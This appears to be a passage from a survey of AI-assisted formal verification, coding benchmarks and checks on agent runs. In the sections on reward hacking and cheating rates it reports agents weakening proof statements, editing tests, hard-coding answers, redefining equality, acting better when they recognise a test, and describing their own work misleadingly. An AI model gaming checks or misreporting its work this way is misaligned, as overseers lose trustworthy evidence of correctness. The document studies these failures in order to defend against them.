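Proving that code meets its specification works only if the agent cannot change what it has to prove. Dafny has one attribute that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof and another that switches off verification for a piece of code. Lean's kernel also accepts axioms without proof. An agent can also edit the postcondition itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

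One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the statement it has to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one agent writes specifications under human guidance and a separate team of agents searches for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. Anthropic took a similar precaution when its agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A separate comparison tool confirmed that the theorem they had proved matched the statement in Lean's mathematical library, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

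This precaution may not always be necessary. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports never catching Claude Opus adding axioms or taking other shortcuts. Even when a mistake in the trusted definitions had weakened a theorem, the model proved the stronger version internally. The paper still recommends writing the trusted base by hand and using the model only for proofs. That seems wise, because one team's experience with one model is little evidence of how another agent will behave under pressure to finish.

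A failed attempt to prove the code correct can also mean that nobody has found the proof yet. Runtime Verification, a formal-methods company, rewrote C code from the Linux kernel in Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean. Ordinary induction did not apply to the translated loops, so the team had to develop one reusable principle for invariants and another for termination. It proved the core result about a known vulnerability, but the full theorem still depended on four unproved lemmas.

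### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows that formal verification can be applied at scale when the specification is simple. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Someone has already written fuzz tests for each library. A fuzz test has an *entry point*, a function that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of such a test into a theorem about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*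 (2026) describes the property. For every input *b*,

size(b) < 64 MB ⇒ the program exits normally on b,

where a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The number of inputs below this limit has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only ever reach a negligible fraction of them.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their length, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines for the same project. The two figures may measure different things. Both are enormous by earlier standards. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the landmark formalisation of the four-colour theorem in 2005 took about 60,000 lines. Because the kernel checks the new proofs, a person has to read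 only the theorems.

The work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude patched them. A proof that required a patch applies to the patched library, not to the copies people already have installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with specifications for targets it could not prove.

The whole project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, whereas Anthropic notes that formal verification has historically required years of expert effort. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C that took experts years to verify. This comparison makes the newer work look more impressive than it is, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, and the fuzz-test theorems show much less. A library that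 returned an empty document for every file would satisfy them, just as a sessions job that wiped the table would exit normally.

The theorems also concern a simplified machine. Each program runs in a single thread with a fixed memory budget and contains all its library code in one file. It runs on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, which has a comparatively simple instruction set. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, a larger version of the standard C library, when the program starts. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes this admission and illustrates the difference with the function that compares two strings. It has 14 instructions in the simpler C library used in the RISC-V work, but 316, including 45 jumps, in the version that glibc selected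 on Leip's x86 machine.

Leip's team has since proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes that the program runs on a specific processor and that the operating system never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main code begins.

Agents can prove more about compiled code than that it won't crash. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied AlphaProof Code to libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the Signal messenger. The agents proved properties such as forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read earlier messages. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, based on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. The proofs apply to unmodified library code on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM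 architecture that most phones use.

Here too, the proof covers only part of the product. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a small program built around one-to-one sessions and messaging. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proof leaves out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing.

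### Programs that are verified against almost nothing

Many evaluations of AI-written verified code report only the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that this figure can mean little. They reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each problem in three collections of short programming tasks, then checked the results at three levels.

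| Check | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts the program (share of all attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| The program has at least one postcondition (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| A postcondition refers to a separately defined specification (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, almost 95 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny proved that these programs terminate and perform no invalid operations, but not that they return the right answer. The postconditions are probably missing because of the example in the prompt, which the researchers copied from the earlier system. It gives expected results as "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore attribute this to the metric rather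 than the system.

The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 attempts, but only 1,270 passed a stricter version of the HumanEval tests. At least 355 accepted programs, more than a fifth, therefore failed a test.

The figure of 1.9 per cent comes from an automatic check that passes if at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues stress that failing this check does not prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition such as "the result equals twice the input" is meaningful but fails if it is written directly in the code. Conversely, a postcondition that mentions a named predicate passes even if that predicate is always true. The 5.3 per cent is easier to interpret, since a program without any postcondition has no proof that its output is correct.

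The researchers also built a system, VCG, which does enforce the link. It has separate agents for planning, specifications, code and proofs, and it does not count a component as verified if its postcondition fails the check. They tested it on two collections of Rust tasks. Among programs whose components were all verified, 11.5 per cent (124 of 1,080) in one collection and 14.8 per cent (229 of 1,545) in the other failed hidden tests.

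A weak specification can produce this result. In an example from the paper, the task is to find the largest number in a list. The postcondition refers to a predicate called MaxCorrect, but the predicate only requires the result to be at least zero, so a function that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes verification. The failure rates don't show how often this happened, because an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that ran the tests or in the tests themselves could also have caused a failure.

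A further check in the second collection tested the specifications directly, by evaluating each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs, much as Lahiri's method does. This was one of the benchmark's four requirements, and the others covered the precondition, the code and the proof. Of the 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535, or 41 per cent, met all four.

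All these results come from one model on short tasks. An agent that receives a strong specification from outside would probably do much better on the second and third levels. But a team that reads "verified" in a pull request can't tell whether the specification was strong without reading the postcondition.

### What a proof takes for granted

The trusted base of a proof about the sessions function has five parts:

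| Part of the trusted base | What must be true for the sessions job | How to gain confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Visitors with a blank expiry time should stay logged in | Examples that the right person has confirmed |
| Model of the environment | The database deletes exactly the records that the job names, and the server's clock is right | Comparison of the model with the real system |
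| Compiler or translator | The running program does what the verified source code does | A verified compiler, or a proof about the compiled program |
| Runtime and libraries | Memory management and the database driver work | Testing, or proofs of their own |
| Proof checker | The verifier accepts only valid proofs | A small kernel, and a second checker |

A specification can undermine a proof in ways that are easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from that condition, and Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. Similarly, if no caller can satisfy a program's precondition, the program can be proved to meet any postcondition.

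Models of real systems also go wrong when an AI writes them unchecked. Tolmach and Klaus cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a TLA+ description of etcd, a distributed database that uses the published Raft protocol. The description passed every check, but it was essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix and had little to do with etcd's own code. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored close to 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program.

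For a Django application, the missing model is a model of Python. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, note that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. They had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean. Before any proof work on a copy begins, the system feeds tens of thousands of inputs to both the copy and CPython and checks that the results match. A second agent later reviews the work. So far, 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of CPython, have passed. The comparison can miss rare differences, but it gives the copies a connection to the real program that the etcd description lacked. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

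Rust is in a better position because Aeneas can mechanically translate a large part of the language into Lean. According to Lean (2026), Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as its engineers write it, without restricting them to a special subset of Rust. Developers can fix a mistake in a mechanical translator's rules for every program at once, which isn't guaranteed with a model that translates each program afresh.

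A proof about source code also depends on the compiler translating that code correctly. Regehr (2026) discusses tests of a C compiler written by Claude, which mistranslated 14 of 101 randomly generated programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. He does not consider it comparable to production compilers such as GCC, so these rates don't apply to them. But a proof about source code would not have revealed any of the errors. Anthropic, Leip, and Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid this dependence by verifying compiled programs. This requires an accurate model of the processor and proofs that handle far more detail.

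Even a program verified in Lean needs ordinary software to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a common compression format. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in Lean's runtime. The theorem about zlib was still true, but the overflow would have left the program's users exposed.

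The proof checker is probably the most reliable of these parts because it is small and many people use it. But Keles reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a model has exploited an error in the kernel. An agent can make thousands of attempts, so flaws that human authors would never have stumbled on matter more.

The trusted base differs from project to project, so readers need to know what it contains. The Ethereum Foundation audited a verification claim for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs depended on the usual assumptions about Lean and the translation, and also on the assumptions that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the mechanism connecting separately verified parts works. The developers had disclosed these assumptions, which made it possible to assess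 them.

A dispute in February 2026 shows why the limits of verification need to be clear. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that teams need to state exactly what they have verified, against which specification and under what assumptions. Cryspen began revising its documentation the same week.

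### Whether AI has made proof routine

Writing proofs now takes much less effort. Lean quotes a member of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. A few years ago, a proposal to prove anything about 123 libraries within weeks would not have been credible.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, accept this and say that their company now attempts targets that were previously out of reach. They object that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of what to assume. In a case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had a model formalise his company's agent toolkit in Lean and sometimes TLA+, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. The bugs were real, and a developer can confirm each of them without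 trusting the formalisation. The proofs do not establish that the toolkit is now correct, because they are about a description that the model wrote itself.

Keles draws a similar distinction between tests and proofs. A failing test yields a bug report that a person can check, whereas a theorem covers every case, so a single error in a definition can invalidate it. He estimates that AI has perhaps multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, while the expert review that used to catch empty theorems has not grown to match. He also doubts that proofs can ever cover software whose correctness is partly a matter of taste, such as user interfaces.

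The large successes fit this account better than the claim that proof is now routine for any program. A single sentence, "The program exits normally", covers all 239 entry points, and people had already written the fuzz tests. The security properties of Signal come from years of published research on the protocol. In both projects, the agents received a statement worth proving and did the work of proving it. VCG had to write its own specifications from short task descriptions. It fully verified only 22 per cent of its attempts on the harder collection, and one in seven of those failed the tests. The models and budgets explain some of that difference, but a clear specification helps greatly.

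Finding a proof can still be hard. Anthropic could not prove every target, and the proof in the Linux example was left four lemmas short of complete. Finding proofs may remain a serious obstacle for systems with many threads or complicated hardware, but it no longer is for small, self-contained functions with a good specification.

The sessions function is of this kind. An agent could prove it correct in minutes, and deciding how to handle blank expiry times would take longer. The larger risk is that reviewers will read too much into the result. Keles recommends never calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties that were proved. An agent following his advice would write in the pull request that the function is proven to return exactly the unexpired sessions from the list it receives, and that no proof covers the query that deletes the rest.

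## Testing and reviewing the changes that agents deliver

The rest of the pull request for the sessions job has no proof, and for most changes to most projects nobody attempts one. Teams rely on tests and review instead, and much of the evidence about how far they can rely on them comes from benchmarks.

### How a benchmark grades a change

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the design of SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade its work. These are of two kinds:

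- tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix
- regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

The agent passes the task only if every test passes. Nobody reads the code.

The agent must not be able to look up the answer. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project history from after the issue, which contains the human fix.

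### Right code that fails and wrong code that passes

Tests are an incomplete specification and can also be unsound. Benchmark builders use *false positive* for wrong code that passes the tests and *false negative* for correct code that fails them. If the tests for the sessions job call a function named `purge_sessions` but the issue never mentions that name, an agent that picks another name will fail even if its code works.

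OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

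In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the task description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

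The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that failed all of these could score at most 84 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data included tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks when OpenAI probed them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench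 Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and counted 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

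The faults again included overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, but some tests also covered too little, so unfinished work could pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so a model that scores 80.3 must have passed some broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

According to OpenAI, the problem arises because developers write the tests in a pull request to check that one change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every other possible solution. A team that reuses its old tests to grade an agent will have the same problem.

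### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test suite checks only how code behaves. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the developers who maintain a project would merge changes that pass SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, of which 265 had passed the automatic grader and 31 had failed it. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

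Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only about 68 per cent. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so an agent whose changes they accept 34 per cent of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. The merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

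Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others passed every test but broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

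When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the grader, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues, which seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. Both findings could be right, since a narrow test may reject working code that a maintainer would have refused anyway for its style. The sample is also small, with 27 issues from three projects.

The study is a poor guide to what agents can do today, because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems, and presents the result as a warning about how to read benchmark scores. It found weak signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but these largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

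### Grading for the merge decision

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer lists *blockers*, the faults that would stop a merge, and other criteria that affect only the quality of the change. The grader then combines several methods:

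- It runs hidden tests. On complex tasks, a model first adapts them to the names and wording that the agent chose, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.
- It checks which files the agent touched and how many lines it changed.
- It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes both before and after the change says nothing about the change.
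- A language model judges matters such as readability against a written criterion.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if the function had printed every line, so no test of behaviour can detect the difference. But if someone later redirects the function's output, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The maintainer had made this problem a reason to block the change.

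A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If 60 per cent of an agent's changes clear every blocker, and those changes meet on average 80 per cent of the criteria by weight, the agent scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent. The share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score and may be much higher, so the score is not a merge rate.

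Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version of FrontierCode from October 2026. Its reference solutions modify 67 per cent more files than those in the previous version, and it puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the request does not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

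These figures can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed, because the tasks are different and much harder. They do suggest that the best current models still often miss things a maintainer cares about that aren't in the request. As in METR's study, the models don't get a chance to revise a draft in response to a maintainer's comments.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which also makes it difficult for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited the SWE-bench tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". Cognition's own checks were evidently needed, because the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged in 80 per cent of the new tasks, and reviews often found subtle cases that the merged code had missed. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole.

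### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without fulfilling the request. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a check, such as a test suite, without doing what the check was meant to measure. If the only visible test for the sessions job checks that {A, B, C} becomes {B, C}, a function that removes any record named A will pass.

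Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 programs from scratch, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features without adding requirements. In a database, for instance, the visible tests join tables and group rows separately, and a held-out test does both in one query. The researchers measure the difference between the two pass rates:

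Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out).

Almost every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the experiment searched through successive versions of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explains only a modest part of the variation.

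The most blatant case was a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored answer, so it scored 97 per cent on the visible tests and zero on the others. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that scored 53 per cent on the visible tests and 43 per cent on the others. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The failure was therefore partly due to the selection rule, which was ordinary software that someone could have written differently.

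Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad, since they report that deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical failure, a database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. A programmer in a hurry could make the same mistake without trying to cheat the tests. It is safer to treat Δ as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

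*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents deliberately cheat to pass tests. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and alters the tests to contradict the task descriptions. One variant changes a single expected value, as if a test required the sessions job to keep A. The other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. A solution that follows these instructions cannot pass, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating.

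GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54 per cent of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with one altered value. Some models mostly edited the tests, against instructions. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded.

### How often newer models cheat

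GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the figures for newer models come from tests that differ from one another. The problems in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview resemble those in *ImpossibleBench*, and *Reward Hacking* summarises the System Card's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a few days' work, which peralice calls very tentative, with an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt the agent to take a shortcut.

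| Model | Test | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with an instruction against hacking |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the instruction |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | Vaid's problems with a faulty test | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vaid's problems with a faulty test | 0% |
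| Claude Opus 5.5 | peralice's tempting tasks | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | peralice's tempting tasks | About 10% |

When two models from the same developer took the same test, the newer one cheated less. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in one experiment and cheated in almost a third of runs in another, so a single cheating rate for a model means little unless readers know which tasks produced it.

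Small changes in what an agent is told or shown can also affect how often it cheats. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 4 of 68 runs when the record of other agents' work was empty. When the instructions added that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, the model cheated in 30 of 68 runs. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it cheated in 94 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs of that kind.

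A model may also behave better when the prompt reveals that it is being tested. In one of peralice's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but this fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. If the Fable 5.2 result holds on other tasks, low shortcut rates in recognisable tests may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

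Peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grader errors because the model's account of its solution sounded honest, even though its numbers differed from those in the code. A reviewer who reads a pull request's description and only skims the changed lines could make the same mistake.

Difficult tasks often seem to prompt models to look for an existing answer instead of working one out. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested did this, mostly on the hardest tasks.

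### Tests that are harder to cheat

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating dropped to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognises the test inputs.

*SpecBench* suggests a compromise, in which the agent works with simple visible tests and the team withholds tests of harder combinations. For the sessions job, the team could hold back a test that combines a blank expiry time with a server clock two hours ahead of UTC. If the team tells the agent which held-out test failed and asks it to try again, that test becomes visible and is less useful as a check.

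Adding visible tests has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combine features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. The extra tests helped where the agent was able to do the work but the earlier tests hadn't required it.

Letting agents end a run by asking for human intervention also helps to reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 this option, its cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, with a fairly small loss of performance on tasks that could be solved. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Stricter prompt wording alone reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent on short problems, but only from 66 to 54 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks, which are larger.

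*Property-based testing* runs the code on generated inputs, as fuzzing does, but also checks each result against a condition that the developer has written, such as the strong postcondition for the sessions job. A table of stored answers would not cover newly generated inputs, so the trick with the C compiler would fail.

The method finds a fault only if the generator produces data that triggers it. Suppose the generator makes 100 tables of five sessions each. If one session in ten has a blank expiry time, the tables will almost certainly include some, and the test will catch a job that deletes them. If the generator always fills in the expiry time, no number of runs will reveal the fault. The generator can also miss rare values. If it draws expiry times evenly from a range of a million seconds, the chance that any of the 500 sessions expires at exactly the moment the job runs is about 1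 in 2,000, so the developer has to tell the generator to try that value.

Someone also has to write the condition or the expected outputs. If an agent misreads blank expiry times and writes both the code and the test, the code will delete C and the test will expect {B}. This test still meets FrontierCode's requirement that the agent's tests fail on the old code, because the old code deleted nothing. Meeting that requirement shows that a test responds to the change, but the test's expected result may still be wrong.

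A second agent that writes tests from the request, without seeing the code, won't copy the code's errors into them, but it can still misread the request in the same way as the first agent. The developer's confirmed example, in which C stays, is more useful for catching such a misreading than any number of model-written tests.

### A second model as reviewer

A model that reads the change can catch problems that tests miss, including edits the agent has made to the tests themselves. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, models that monitored other agents caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, where changes span several files. Zhao and colleagues cite one benchmark in which model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did, but another in which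 GPT-5.2 detected only 63 per cent of cases.

Newer models are probably better at this, but Vaid's result comes from programming problems that each contained one faulty test, so it may not apply to a change that spans thirty files. A team also needs to know how much honest work its reviewer rejects.

In Vaid's experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Of the 172 agents that saw another agent's cheat in the shared record, 59 went on to cheat, although the record nearly always marked the cheat they saw as rejected. Teams that run several agents should probably keep each agent's rejected code out of what the other agents read.

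These experiments all concern cheating, which leaves visible traces such as an odd special case or an altered test. An honest misreading leaves no such traces, and a reviewer that shares it won't notice the mistake. Suppose an author model makes a mistake in 20 of 100 changes. A reviewer that misses one mistake in ten at random lets 2 faulty changes through on average. If the reviewer shares the author's misreading in 5 of the 20, it misses all 5 and an average of 1.5 of the other 15, so 6.5 get through instead of 2.

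These studies give no figure for the size of the shared part in code review. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who found that two wrong specifications shared the same error about a quarter of the time. That supports only the claim that shared mistakes are too common to ignore. Using a reviewer model from another company may reduce them, though models from different companies learn from much of the same public code.

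In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named insufficient test coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, named it in 4.1 per cent. This was the largest difference between the two groups. If the engineers were right, it suggests that models are least dependable at noticing what a test suite leaves out.

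For the sessions job, a reviewing model should therefore get the original request and the confirmed example along with the code. If it gets only a query that deletes C and a test that expects {B}, it has little basis for flagging an error, because the query and the test agree.

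## Stating rules for a whole run and checking them

Tests and reviewers check the change an agent delivers. The three repository rules for the sessions job concern how the agent produced that change: the tests must pass after the last edit and before the pull request, a person must approve schema changes, and the agent must not access the production database. Checking these rules therefore requires the trajectory.

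### From a log to a sequence of events

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) represents each step of a run by the tool's name, arguments and result, and the step's position in the run. A rule about testing needs simpler events, such as "edit" or "tests pass", so a program has to convert each step into one. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) does this for coding agents with fixed text rules that sort steps into 13 kinds, including clean edits, edits that cause a syntax error, and passing and failing test runs. No model is involved in the labelling, so the same log always produces the same sequence of events.

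For the rule on tests, the checker needs to track only three events: *edit*, *pass* (the full test suite passes) and *pr* (the agent opens a pull request).

### Temporal logic over a finite run

Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a version for finite sequences, which suits agents because their runs end. It has four temporal operators:

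| Formula | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| X p | there is a next step and p holds there |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then |

"No pull request until the tests pass" is almost ¬pr U pass, but this formula requires the tests to pass eventually. An agent that gives up without opening a pull request has not broken the rule. The weaker operator W allows for this: p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p. The rule on tests is then

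G(edit → (¬pr W pass)).

After every edit, the agent must not open a pull request until the tests have passed. A run might have four events: edit, tests pass, edit, open pull request.

| Step | Event | Does edit → (¬pr W pass) hold here? | State of the checker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | Yes, the tests pass at step 2, before any pull request | waiting |
| 2 | pass | Yes, this step is not an edit | clear |
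| 3 | edit | No, a pull request follows and no passing test run comes first | waiting |
| 4 | pr | Yes, this step is not an edit | violated |

The formula fails at step 3, and G requires it to hold at every step, so the run violates the rule. The simpler formula ¬pr W pass would not have caught this violation, because it requires only that the tests pass at some point before the first pull request, and they passed at step 2.

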